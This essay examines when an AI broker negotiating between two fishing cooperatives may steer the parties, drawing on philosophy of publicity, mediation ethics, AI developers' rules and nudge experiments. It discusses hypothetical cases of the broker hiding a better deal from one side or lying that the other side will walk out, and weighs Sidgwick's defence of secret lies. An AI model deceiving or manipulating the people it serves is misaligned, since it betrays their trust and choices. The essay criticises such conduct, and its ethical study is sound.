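Under a rule against misleading omissions, a broker can be at fault for what it left out even if the deal did little harm to anyone. The publicity test applies a similar idea to everything a broker does to steer people. The broker that showed South only deal D would have to tell South something like, "We had also found a deal worth 6 to you, and we kept quiet about it because you would have held out for it." South's delegates would surely be annoyed, but people get annoyed at fair things too. Philosophers have also meant several different things by publicity.

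### From Kant to the cafeteria

Immanuel Kant stated the principle in an appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), his essay on how states could end war. He wrote that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the rule behind the action) is incompatible with publicity. Kant thought that if people have to hide a maxim for it to succeed, or can't admit to it without turning everybody against them, the maxim must be unjust.

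One of Kant's examples is a ruler who promises to help another state but reserves the right to break the promise if his own state's survival depends on it. If he said so openly, nobody would want him as an ally. Another is a large state that plans to annex a small one that divides its territory. If it announced this, the small states would unite, or rival powers would compete for the small state. Kant also used the test to condemn rebellion against tyrants, because a people couldn't set up a ruler while announcing that it would sometimes overthrow him. The ruler, however, could announce that he would execute rebels, because he was strong enough not to need secrecy.

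That result is a reason to be wary of the test. Kant himself said that a maxim that fails it is unjust, but one that passes may still be unjust, because people with far more power than everyone else don't need to hide their plans.

He added a more hopeful principle, that a maxim which *needs* publicity to succeed agrees with both justice and politics. He left the details for another occasion, but the idea fits one part of a broker's job well. If North and South overfish only because each doubts the other, the broker can announce both sides' promises to fish less, which works only if both sides hear them.

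The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) points out that Kant seems to have had an ideal, rational public in mind, but that his examples depend on how real people and states would react. Real neighbours might ruin a plan that a fair-minded public would accept, or put up with an unjust one because they were frightened.

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, makes publicity a condition on the principles that people would choose for their society without knowing their own place in it. They must assume that everyone will know as much about the principles as if they had all agreed to them. A principle that everyone follows without realising that others follow it too fails this condition. Rawls also wanted people to be able to tell whether others were complying. G. A. Cohen thought this further requirement was too strict. If a husband says his back hurts too much to do the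 washing-up, his wife can't measure the pain, but the two can still aim in good faith at a fair division of the housework. Cohen's reply suits a marriage better than a brokered deal, because a wife has years of evidence about her husband's good faith and South has only a one-page offer to go on.

Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* borrows the idea from Rawls, who applied it to the basic principles of a society, and uses it for much narrower choices, such as where a cafeteria puts its fruit. Under their publicity principle, a government may choose only policies that it is both able and willing to defend publicly to its citizens. Their practical reason is that a government that gets caught faces embarrassment or worse. They consider respect a more important reason, because a government that couldn't defend its policies in public is treating its citizens as tools. The word "willing" makes the result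 depend on the officials, and shameless officials are willing to defend almost any policy. Hansen and Jespersen (2013) argue in *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* that a nudge can satisfy the principle and still be unacceptable.

### Sidgwick's defence of secrecy

Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, who judged actions by how much happiness they produce overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), he argued that it may be right to do something in secret that it would be wrong to do or recommend openly.

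Sidgwick's example was lying. An occasional lie may do some good, but if people generally came to believe that useful lies were legitimate, they would gradually lose their reluctance to lie, which would be a disaster. He thought universal celibacy would also be a disaster, but that society can openly allow celibacy because most people will want to marry anyway. He also said that the opinion that secrecy can make an action right should itself be kept fairly secret.

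A broker could use the same reasoning. Suppose it could raise North and South from 3 points each to 6 each by falsely telling each side that the other was about to walk out. If it does this once and nobody finds out, each side gains 3 points. But if it announces that it tells helpful lies, nobody will believe the next thing it says. So Sidgwick's argument could support telling the lie while opposing any announcement that the broker tells such lies.

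Bernard Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residence of a colonial governor. Under it, a few enlightened people know the principles that govern everyone's lives, and they manage the other people. The legal philosopher David Luban thinks Sidgwick's extra step is worse, and calls it conspiratorial.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend Sidgwick's view that an act can be right in secret but wrong in the open if its consequences decide whether it is right and secrecy changes those consequences. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, distinguishes three versions of the requirement that a moral theory be fit for public knowledge and argues that the usual arguments for them fail. Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), instead holds that moral rules must be suitable for teaching, guiding behaviour and justifying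 one's conduct to other people.

Defenders of secrecy have a good point about moral theories. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, calls a theory esoteric if, supposing it is true, it gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it. It is hard to see why a true theory couldn't be esoteric. But North and South can object to their broker without settling which moral theory is true. They hired it to work for them, so they can reasonably expect it to justify its conduct to them, whatever it owes anyone else.

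Sidgwick's argument also fits an AI broker badly on its own terms, because it works only for acts that stay rare and secret. A person might tell one useful lie in a lifetime and never reveal it, but a broker running the same software in a thousand bays would tell that lie a thousand times, and one leaked instruction would expose all of them.

### Four ways to vary the test

People who agree that steering should be "transparent" may be agreeing to very different things.

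| What varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether South hears about it | The broker could tell South | The broker does tell South |
| How much detail | "We show the deal with the largest total" | "We found deal A and left it out" |
| When | After South has signed | Before South signs |
| What has to happen | South still signs | South accepts that the broker may work this way |

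*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens 2008) is the usual source for the distinction between disclosing a general policy and disclosing a particular move. Bovens imagines a government trying to reduce obesity by splicing images of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Thaler and Sunstein object to this because it isn't transparent, and they don't think announcing the use of subliminal images would help. Yet a government could also announce that it uses nudges, which they support. So announcing the general method, which Bovens calls type interference transparency, can't explain why they accept nudges but reject subliminal images.

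Bovens thinks the difference lies in the particular case. Someone in a cafeteria line can notice that the fruit comes before the cake, but nobody can notice a subliminal image without special equipment. Disclosing each particular influence is called token interference transparency. Bovens doesn't require a sign beside the fruit explaining the research, because he thinks these techniques work best when people are unaware of them (a claim that experimenters have since tested). He asks only that a watchful person be able to spot each nudge and the intention behind it. This lets people who never wanted the nudges expose them, and it keeps a check on the government.

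Only some of the broker's levers meet this standard. If the broker says that deal B gives South one point more than no deal, an alert delegate can notice that this is only one way of putting it. But if the broker leaves out deal A, even a watchful delegate can't tell from the offer that anything is missing. Hansen, in *Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation*, sets a slightly stricter standard than Bovens does. He calls a nudge transparent if the people it affects can work out who is steering them, why, and how.

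The freedom to refuse doesn't depend on disclosure. South could turn down D without knowing how the broker had chosen it. De Marco and Douglas, in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility*, likewise argue that people can resist a nudge even if it isn't transparent.

Disclosure is more useful to South before it signs, because it can then ask for A. If South learns about A only afterwards, it can complain and hire someone else next year, but it is too late to change this season's deal. Later disclosure still does some good, since a broker that expects it has a reason to behave.

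People often confuse the last two versions in the table, perhaps because Kant did. South might still sign D if it knew about A but the broker offered nothing else. The steering would then still work if disclosed, but South wouldn't accept that the broker had a right to do it. Conversely, suppose South's delegates know that they dither, and they ask the broker to give them a deadline a day earlier than the real one. If the broker tells them each time which day is real, the trick stops working, though they approve of it. Bovens observes that the tricks people play on themselves also work best when they can half forget them.

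If steering stops working on people who notice it, that is still evidence about whether they endorse the reasons it relied on. Bovens gives the example of buyers who add an expensive radio to a new car, though they would never pay that much for the same radio the next day. When somebody points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. Some decide against the radio, and others may decide that it would be worth buying the next day too. Either way, they don't accept having just spent a lot on a car as a reason to buy the radio.

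### Four things a mediator might do

Human mediators have argued about this kind of steering for years. *Mediation Manipulation* (2019), a set of readings from the EDNY ADR Department, the mediation office of a New York federal court, reprints a 2000 column by the law professor James Coben. He called manipulation and deception mediation's "dirty little secret" and wrote that experienced clients expected them but inexperienced ones were "not so lucky". He had been stunned by how many mediators at a bar association event thought encouraging the parties to skip lunch was a good tactic.

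Coben and Love (2010), in *Trick or Treat*, take a milder view. They say that all useful mediation is manipulative in the sense of skilful handling, and that it becomes a problem when it is unfair or tricky. They ask two questions about any move. Does it support the parties' self-determination, for example by helping them understand what is at stake, what the other side is saying and what their options are? And is it consistent with the integrity of the mediator and the process, so that it isn't devious and doesn't disadvantage one side? A move is more likely to be ethically sound if both answers are yes. They worry more about moves that are more hidden.

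Here is how they judge four moves.

| Move | Verdict | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The mediator has read that warm drinks inspire warm thoughts, so she serves coffee and tea | Acceptable | The drinks arguably make people feel good, everyone can see them, and they give no inside advantage to a client who mediates often |
| She calls custody and visits "parenting arrangements" | Seems benign if she does it with both sides, but carries a risk | Careful wording can counter the biases of people in conflict, but experienced clients may be more immune to it, so she could explain what she is doing |
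| She presents one side's offer as her own, because people discount offers from an opponent | She shouldn't falsely claim it | She can ask whether the party would value it differently if it came from her, or float it as a hypothetical without naming a source |
| She hides a half-second message urging generosity in a slide show of seascapes | Unacceptable | It is tricky and undermines the integrity of the process, whether or not it works |

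The verdict on the drinks seems right, but visibility can't be the whole reason for it. The parties can see the cup, but not that the mediator chose hot tea because of a study. Under Hansen's definition, the tea would not be a transparent nudge, since they can't work out what it is for. It is acceptable because they probably wouldn't mind if she told them. Coben and Love are more wary of a mediator who secretly pumps the smell of fresh cookies into the room. They think this leans toward the devious, even though the smell would presumably affect people in much the same way as a plate of cookies on the table.

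The "parenting arrangements" label is a harder case than it looks. A mediator could explain that "custody" sounds like a prize that one parent wins, and many parents would agree. But a mother who thinks the father is dangerous may want sole custody, and to her, using the new label means taking for granted that both of them will go on being parents in the ordinary way. She might object strongly if she noticed this, so using the same words with both sides doesn't guarantee that the words are fair to both.

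With the borrowed offer, the mediator can stop lying without revealing whose idea it was, by asking, "What would you think of this?" She could tell both sides at the start that she will sometimes suggest ideas without saying where they came from, and it is hard to see why either would mind. She would find it harder to tell them that she will sometimes lie about the source.

The hidden message fails every version of the test that concerns the particular move. The mediator could say in her brochure that she uses subliminal images, but clients still couldn't tell when she was using them or what message they contained. They would have to trust that she was urging both of them equally to be generous.

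Coben and Love warn mediators not to assume that openness makes a technique less effective. They also approve of quite forceful steering. In one commercial case, a plaintiff told the mediator Margaret Shaw during a break that he was having trouble paying his mortgage. When the talks later reached an impasse, she reminded him that the money on offer would pay it off, and he saw the offer differently. She did this openly and gave him a real reason to settle. But she would have been wrong to tell the other side about the mortgage, because they could have used it to hold their offer down.

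### What AI developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written rules on undisclosed influence. Anthropic's are in its constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the January 2026 version, if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude also shouldn't create false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing, though it may decline to share information.

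This rule about comfort applies to each act of influence, and it requires only that Claude could disclose the influence, not that it does. It also depends on what Claude is comfortable with, rather than on what the people it influences would accept. If training had left a model comfortable with one-sided offers, it could pass easily. The rule is therefore useful as a warning sign, as the document presents it, but South couldn't rely on it alone.

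The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec are more direct. By default, the assistant shouldn't mislead users by lying or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change their understanding. It also shouldn't steer them in pursuit of its own agenda, for instance by concealing relevant facts or by selective emphasis. If South's delegates are the users, hiding A looks like a plain breach of the rule against withholding information.

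The case is less clear if the firm that runs the broker has told it to show only the deal with the largest total. The model then has no agenda of its own, and both developers let businesses restrict what their models do and discuss. Anthropic's document adds that a business may limit how Claude helps users but may not turn it against them. South could argue that hiding A turns the broker against it, and the firm would reply that South still gained half a point.

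### Secrets that a broker should keep

The publicity test would condemn a lot of harmless secrecy if it were applied to every detail. Suppose South tells the broker in confidence that it would settle for 3.5, and North says it would settle for 4. If the broker passes on South's figure, North can offer 3.5 and refuse to move. Disclosing the figures would defeat the purpose of asking for them in confidence, and a broker that keeps them to itself isn't overriding anybody's choices.

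The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point with the example of a police raid on the mafia. If the police announced the date, the mafiosi would hide, but nobody would conclude from this that the raid was unjust. The natural fix is to apply the test to the general rule instead of the details of one case. The police can say publicly that they carry out surprise raids, just as the broker can say that it asks both sides for their limits and never passes them on.

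The broker may even have to refuse to say whether it has been given a limit. American agencies sometimes neither confirm nor deny that a document exists, because admitting that it does would reveal the secret. If the broker said "South hasn't given us a limit" whenever that was true, North could infer from its silence that South had given one. The broker can announce this practice too, and both sides can see why it protects them.

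This repair lets almost anything pass if someone words the rule broadly enough. The broker couldn't announce the rule "We leave out deal A so that South won't ask for it." But "We leave out information that would get in the way of a good agreement" covers the same conduct and sounds respectable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a court system that really aims at peace but keeps it better if people believe the aim is justice. Officials couldn't announce this, but they could perhaps announce that an institution may let people mistake one of its legitimate goals for another whenever that serves the real one better. Nobody has found a principled way to say how general the rule should be.

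In Luban's view, the fact that disclosure would ruin a plan is a sign of injustice only if the reaction that ruins it rests at least partly on morally justifiable grounds. This test handles the bay case fairly well. If South heard about A, it would hold out for A, and with good reason, because A is better for South and North would gain from it too. The broker's need to hide A therefore counts against the broker. If North heard South's limit, it would use it to press South for a worse deal. That gives North no complaint about how the broker treated it, since the broker keeps North's limit secret too. The mafiosi have no good complaint about the surprise either.

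Luban's repair requires a judgment about which reactions are justified, so the publicity test can't be the simple experiment Kant hoped for. People who think hard bargaining is fair might say that North has every right to use whatever it can find out, but they would have to admit that North agreed to a process in which it wouldn't find this out.

Another repair is to negotiate in private and disclose the terms afterward. Jon Elster recommends that assemblies drafting constitutions use secret committees followed by public debate. Secrecy allows serious discussion without the grandstanding that full publicity encourages, and the later debate ensures that any bargain struck in private can withstand exposure. A broker could hear both sides in private and then, before anybody signs, give both of them the quotas under all four deals. It could show each side only its own points. South would then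 learn that A was worth 6 to it and D only 3.5, while North's figures on its costs would stay protected. Without North's points, South would find it harder to judge how lopsided D was, though the quotas would give it a fair idea.

### Pressure that works in the open

The test can also make the opposite mistake and pass steering that it ought to catch. Kant's large state wouldn't need to hide its plans if it knew that nobody would help the small state. The stronger a ruler is, the more openly he can state his plans. A broker that controls the inspections, the paperwork and the only boat to the mainland can openly tell South that it will get D or nothing.

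Rawls discusses a bargaining problem that shows how respectable this can look. In 1955 R. B. Braithwaite worked out how two musicians, Matthew and Luke, should divide the evenings for playing. Matthew, a trumpeter, would rather they both play at once than have neither play, while Luke, a pianist, prefers silence to the noise of both. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and the calculation gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17. Nothing is hidden from Luke, who could check every line of the arithmetic and still find that he gets fewer evenings because he minds the noise more.

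Rawls denies that sharing according to threat advantage is a conception of justice at all. He excludes it by requiring that principles rank people's claims on grounds independent of their power to intimidate, which is a separate condition from publicity. So even for Rawls, publicity alone doesn't protect the weaker side.

One way to strengthen the test is to require acceptance, and to count it only from people with alternatives good enough that they could refuse. The broker would have to defend "D or nothing" to a South that had other brokers to choose from and a month before the season opened, and it is hard to see how it could. This version is close to Kant's ideal public, and it catches open bullying. But it brings back the difficulty with hypothetical consent, because the broker would be relying on what an imaginary South would say. The test is therefore better for condemning steering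 than for excusing it. The real South has a grievance if the imaginary one would object, but the broker should still ask the real South even if the imaginary one would agree.

Coben and Love's second question is a simpler safeguard, since a move can fail it by putting one side at a disadvantage. They worry especially about techniques that work on a person who mediates once in a lifetime but not on an insurance company's lawyer who mediates every week. They also think it is probably fine for a mediator to delay lunch if the parties themselves want to use their hunger as a deadline and she is open about it, but not if she does it to wear them down. She could wear them down openly, and people who were tired and hungry enough might still sign.

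Publicity can also expose people with little power to pressure. John Stuart Mill thought that citizens should vote openly because they owe the public an account of how they use their vote. But he accepted the secret ballot as the lesser evil where powerful people could punish voters. Jeremy Bentham generally preferred secrecy in elections for a similar reason. A skipper in South who owes money to a fish merchant may not want to raise his hand against a deal the merchant likes. If the broker asks South's members to approve its methods, it should describe those methods openly and let the members vote in secret.

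## Whether steering still works when people are told about it

Bovens thought that nudges work best when people are unaware of them. If he is right, a broker has a reason to keep quiet about its methods. In 2011 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, said that governments should ideally tell people directly about nudges. But it accepted nudges that a perceptive person could spot, partly because telling people might weaken the effect.

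### Ticked boxes on a medical form

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Warning* with hypothetical advance directives, forms that tell doctors what treatment a person wants if they become too ill to say. The participants were Carnegie Mellon alumni and New York Times readers, about 50 years old on average and better educated than most Americans. The article gives their number as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another.

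On the form, participants first chose a general goal, such as living as long as possible or relieving pain. They could then accept or refuse each of five treatments, including dialysis and feeding tubes, or leave the decision to someone else. Some participants got a form with the life-prolonging answers already ticked, and others got one with the comfort answers ticked. Anyone who disagreed with a ticked answer had to tick another box and initial it.

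Before they started, some people read that a default takes effect unless someone acts to change it, and that the researchers had split participants into two groups with opposite answers ticked. The others read this only after finishing. Everyone then filled in a second form with nothing ticked. The table shows how often people chose comfort, averaged over the five treatments.

| What people knew | Comfort ticked at first | Prolonging life ticked at first | Gap |
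|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the defaults (first form) | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Told before the first form (first form) | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| Told after the first form (second form) | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues concluded that policymakers can tell people about defaults without weakening their effect much. That seems to understate the loss, since the effect was more than 40% smaller among people warned beforehand. In that group, the effect was statistically significant when averaged across the five treatments, but dialysis was the only individual treatment with a significant effect.

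The loss was also uneven between the two forms. Among people whose form favoured prolonging life, those who had read the warning chose comfort 11 percentage points more often than those who hadn't. Among people whose form favoured comfort, the difference was only 4 points. More than three quarters of every group had named comfort as their general goal, so the warning may mostly have helped people whose form steered them away from what they wanted.

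The defaults had no effect on the general goal, with or without a warning. People presumably had firmer views about the goal than about dialysis. South's delegates will know whether they want to keep fishing, but they may have no settled view about how often inspectors should board their boats. A draft contract could probably still steer them on inspections, even after a warning.

Oddly, the gap survived on the second form, where nothing was ticked and everyone had to answer again. Loewenstein and colleagues don't know why. The first form may have led people to think of reasons for its pre-ticked answers, or they may not have bothered to think again.

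Nobody's treatment depended on these answers. People also learned from the warning that others had the opposite boxes ticked, so they had no reason to read the ticks as advice. But a hospital or a broker usually picks its default on purpose. Loewenstein and colleagues guess that a disclosed default would have more influence if people knew that policymakers had chosen it as the best option. That is plausible for a hospital, but South might trust a default less if it knew that the broker had chosen it.

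### Later studies of defaults

In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which participants chose how much to contribute to reducing carbon emissions, with a default amount already filled in. Some participants learned that the default might influence them, some learned its purpose, and some learned both. The default raised contributions, and none of these messages significantly changed its effect. They also found no evidence that reactance, the urge to resist pressure on one's freedom to choose, made a difference.

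The result is less certain than it sounds. In an earlier working paper, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues (2016) described the findings on one of the messages as "somewhat inconclusive". That message told people the default might influence them, which came closest to disclosing how a nudge works. Also, when an experiment finds no significant difference, there may still be a real one.

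Most later studies had similar results. *Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviewed experiments on disclosed nudges and found only one study of defaults with real stakes in which disclosure reduced the default's effect. In that study, by Gråd, Erlandsson and Tinghög, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62 to 50 per cent. In a few other experiments, at least one disclosure message made people follow the default more.

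*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) is the newest meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones). An earlier version, *‘Fear of the Light’?*, pooled 19 studies and found no difference in effectiveness between the two kinds of nudge. SInnoPSis (2025), a University of Cyprus research group that includes two of the researchers, describes the published result more strongly. It says transparent nudges are just as effective as covert ones, if not more so, but adds that the number of studies is small. Defaults account for 88 per cent of the effects in the published analysis, and all but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory.

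Michaelsen doubts that these experiments compare people who know about a nudge with people who don't. In several of them, about half of the participants or fewer could answer simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure they had just seen. Some people also notice a nudge without being told about it. In two studies by van Rookhuijzen and colleagues, about a third of participants noticed an undisclosed default, compared with almost 60 per cent when a message pointed it out.

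This could be misleading. If a default stopped working on anyone who noticed it but affected everyone else equally, it would still work without a message on the two thirds who hadn't noticed it. With a message, it would work on about 40 per cent. The average effect would shrink by about two fifths, and researchers would report that the default had survived disclosure, even though it no longer worked on anyone who knew about it. The gap in the advance-directive experiment shrank by about that much. Its participants may well have read the warning more carefully, but the averages alone can't rule out this explanation.

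A disclosure can itself be a nudge. Michaelsen describes an experiment in which the disclosure message seemed to influence people more than the default did. If a broker writes, "We've filled in the quota that most helps the bay", South may respond to the appeal to help the bay rather than to learning about the default. The effect of the wording could then hide any influence the default lost by being disclosed.

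There is much less evidence about the broker's other ways of steering people. In one study that listed products in order of their carbon footprint, disclosing the reason for the order didn't change what people chose. But *To follow or not to follow the herd?* (Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz, 2021) tested a social-norm message encouraging people to choose a riskier lottery with a bigger prize. According to Michaelsen, the message became less effective when the researchers disclosed it.

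Hiding an option is different because we don't need an experiment to know that full disclosure undoes it. If the broker tells South that it left out deal A, South knows about A. A vaguer notice, such as "we show only the deal with the largest total", would leave A hidden. We would have to test how many delegates would then ask to see the other deals, because results about ticked boxes don't show it.

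### Telling people that a player is a machine

Another kind of disclosure tells people who or what they are dealing with. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for at least 50 rounds with either another person or a bot. The bot ran a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged cheating. The researchers told about half of the participants truthfully whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the rest the opposite.

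| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 people | 180 people |
| Bot | 160 people | 188 people |

People who played with bots cooperated 46 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for those who played with humans. Both averages include people whose partner was correctly labelled as a bot or a human and people whose partner was mislabelled. Believing that the partner was a bot lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, a larger difference than the partner itself made. A bot that people believed was human therefore got more cooperation than a real human did, but it lost this advantage when people knew it was a bot.

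The label made no significant difference in the first round. From the second round on, people cooperated less with a partner they thought was a bot, regardless of how it had played so far. Cooperation between people declined during the game, while the bots kept cooperation steady, so by the end openly labelled bots did about as well as openly labelled humans.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried an honest remedy, telling 190 people that their partner was a bot and that players tend to do better if they treat the bot like a human. The advice made little difference to how these people behaved.

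Even someone who would be happy to be fooled can't agree to it at the time, because a bot that asks permission to pass as human reveals that it is a bot. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out that people would have to accept a general policy beforehand. They leave open whether such a policy could be ethical.

The games took place between December 2017 and January 2018, before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. People may have become more used to machines since then, but a much newer study also found a drawback to the AI label.

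In that newer study, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) analysed the play of 2,234 people in the United States who bargained in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had two minutes to divide 12 points, which lost value as time passed. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human, and none knew their own label.

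In groups with both labels, players labelled human earned an average of £0.879 a round and players labelled AI earned £0.725, a gap of about £0.15, or roughly 18 per cent of the human-labelled players' earnings. Some participants had read that AI players acted independently, and others had read that they acted for a person who had delegated decisions to them. The gap was £0.16 under the first description and just under £0.15 under the second. Godazgar and colleagues couldn't rule out a modest effect of the description, but they found little evidence that describing AI players as acting for a person reduces the gap.

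The AI label affected the terms of a deal more than it affected who was in it. AI-labelled players were in 83.5 per cent of final agreements and human-labelled players in 88.2 per cent, but most of the gap in payoffs came from AI-labelled players getting less in the deals that included them. The penalty began with the opening offers, when human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered about 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the AI. Even when all three players accepted a deal, human-labelled players earned about £0.12 more than AI-labelled players. The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

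If the same happens outside the laboratory, South could end up worse off for openly labelling the AI agent it sends to negotiate with North. But real AI agents might bargain differently from people, and this game let two players exclude the third, which can't happen in a deal between two cooperatives. About 1,000 of the 3,249 people who joined a group are missing from the analysis, mostly because they dropped out, and it is unclear whether the labels affected who left.

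Both experiments disclosed who was acting, but neither explained how the choice had been arranged. These are separate disclosures, since a broker can announce on every page that it is an AI and still show South only deal D, and a human mediator can explain exactly how she chose the order of the offers. So the ten-point penalty in the cooperation game doesn't show that people resist steering once they understand it. The participants were also reacting to a partner or a rival, and the broker in the bay is neither.

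### A shared field of flowers

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) come closer to the broker's situation, because in some experiments they told players how an allocation rule worked. Four players shared a field of 200 flowers. Each round, a "manager" handed out flowers from the field, and each player decided how many to keep as earnings and how many to return. The number returned grew by 40 per cent, but the field could never hold more than 200 flowers and couldn't recover once it was empty.

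If everyone keeps 29 per cent of the flowers they get and returns the rest, the field grows back to about its original size each round and can last forever. But each player is tempted to keep more. A returned flower becomes 1.4 flowers in the field, but if the manager shares everything equally, the player who returned it can expect only 0.35 of a flower back in the next round.

Under equal sharing, only 5 per cent of the groups finished all 40 rounds with all four players still receiving flowers. A proportional manager, which gave each player a share of the field equal to their share of the last round's returns, kept 60 per cent of games going. But it never kept all four players in, because anyone who returned nothing got nothing from then on.

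The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, then trained an AI planner to be the manager. They first trained neural networks to imitate how people had played earlier games, then let the planner practise on these virtual players, rewarding it for the total amount the players took home. Forty groups of real people then played with the planner, without any explanation of its strategy.

With the planner in charge, 65 per cent of games lasted all 40 rounds, and all four players were still active in 55 per cent of those games. Koster and colleagues report that players took home about 150 per cent more in total than under the proportional manager. Earnings were also more equal. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is zero when everyone earns the same, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4.

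The planner shared more equally when the field was full. When flowers were scarce, it favoured players who tended to return them. It usually cut off a player who returned nothing for one to five rounds, and then made a generous offer to bring them back.

The trained network was hard to explain, so the researchers wrote a simpler rule that behaves in a similar way. If *R* is the number of flowers in the field, a player's offer is

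offer = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (the player's share of the last round's returns), where *w* = (*R*/200)²².

The first part is an equal share and the second is a reward for returning flowers. Because of the large exponent, the equal share hardly counts until the field is almost full. A player who returned nothing last round gets 50 flowers if the field holds 200, about 15 if it holds 190, and about 4 if it holds 180. At 150 the offer is less than a tenth of a flower. Players could return only whole flowers, so a player offered that little couldn't contribute.

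In the next experiment, players with the simple rule read in the instructions that the manager tends to give flowers to everyone when there are many, and more to those who returned the most when there are few. Players with the trained planner were told only that it aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. Both managers produced higher total earnings than the proportional one, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule produced the most equal earnings of the three.

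The researchers then retrained the planner on more data and compared it with the simple rule again, using 80 groups for each. This time players earned slightly more with the planner, but the simple rule was again more equal. Players also rated how much they agreed with eight statements about their manager, listed in the article's preprint, *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024). They judged the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were keener to play with it again.

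That comparison isn't a fair test of whether people prefer the rule itself, because the rule's players knew how it worked, while the planner's players knew only what the planner was for. The rule's players may have liked the explanation or the more equal earnings.

No group played under the simple rule without an explanation, so we can't tell exactly how disclosure changed the rule's effect. Some indirect evidence suggests that disclosure did little harm. The virtual players imitated people who had played without any explanation of the manager's strategy, yet their results predicted fairly well how real groups would do after reading one.

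In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Total earnings under the retrained planner rose from the first game to the third, so its influence didn't wear off as people got used to it. Earnings under the proportional manager fell. Its players had read that the field could last forever if everyone kept 29 per cent, but like North and South, they could understand the problem and still fail to solve it.

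I think a rule like this still works when people are told about it, though for a different reason than a default does. Unlike planners that rearrange who plays with whom, this manager changes what each player can expect to gain. A player who knows that returning flowers brings a larger offer has more reason to return them. The broker's inspections and fines should work the same way, since a fine deters only people who know about it. But the players in the flower game couldn't turn down the manager or its rule, whereas South could turn down the broker.

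### Going along with a disclosed nudge

So defaults usually kept much of their effect when people learned about them, at least in experiments, and an allocation rule worked well with players who knew how it operated. Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and Kantorowicz argue that people who keep following a nudge when they know it is there and how it works are signaling that they don't object to the choice.

The advance directives are a problem for this argument. Even with a warning, people chose comfort about ten points more often on one form than on the other, so some of them would have gone along with either default. If accepting a default shows that people don't object to it, these people don't object to having dialysis or to refusing it. They may indeed not mind either way, but that gives a hospital no reason to tick one box rather than the other. They may also have minded but not taken in the warning,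 or been tired of filling in forms.

The difference between influence and approval was clearer in the flower game. The retrained planner got people to sustain the field and earn slightly more than they did under the simple rule, yet they liked the planner less and would rather have replaced it. The different explanations make it hard to know why they preferred the simple rule. The researchers learned of the preference by asking people, since their behaviour in the game wouldn't have revealed it.

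Approval can also depend on when people find out about a nudge. Michaelsen cites two experiments in which people thought worse of whoever had designed a nudge when they learned about it only afterwards. In some other experiments, telling people beforehand did not lower their opinion of the designer. A broker that gets South to sign with an undisclosed default may therefore keep its deal but lose South's trust if South finds out later. The signature won't reveal this, so the broker would have to ask South's delegates whether they mind the default while they can still change it.

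## Whether AI brokers raise joint gains, and who receives them

In the flower game, players earned more in total under the AI planner and their earnings were more equal, but higher total earnings don't always come with more equal ones. The joint gain from a deal is the sum of what the parties gain over having no deal. Deal D has a larger joint gain than deal A, but South gets less from it. A larger total therefore doesn't show that everyone did better, or that the people who did worse would know it.

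### Influencing who deals with whom

An AI can raise the joint gain without proposing any terms. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) put people in online networks of 16, each linked at first to about four others. In each of 30 rounds, a player could cooperate, paying 5 cents per neighbour to give each neighbour 10 cents, or defect, paying and giving nothing. Two linked players who both cooperated gained 5 cents each, but either could have gained 10 by defecting alone. The players faced the same temptation as North and South, except that each had to make the same choice toward all neighbours.

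After each round, a few players got a chance to add or cut a link. Shirado and Christakis added 16 simple bots, one for each player, which offered more such chances. When the bots offered only to cut links to people who had just defected, cooperation rose from 60.4 per cent in the first round to 79.4 per cent in the last. Without bots, it fell from 65.1 to 36.4 per cent. The experiments involved 1,024 people, but the rise comes from only eight groups, or 128 people, and by chance these groups started below the average of 68.2 per cent.

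Players could ignore the bots' offers, and they knew whether the person at the other end of the link had cooperated in the last round. A player could add or cut a link without the other person's consent, so a defector could lose neighbours involuntarily.

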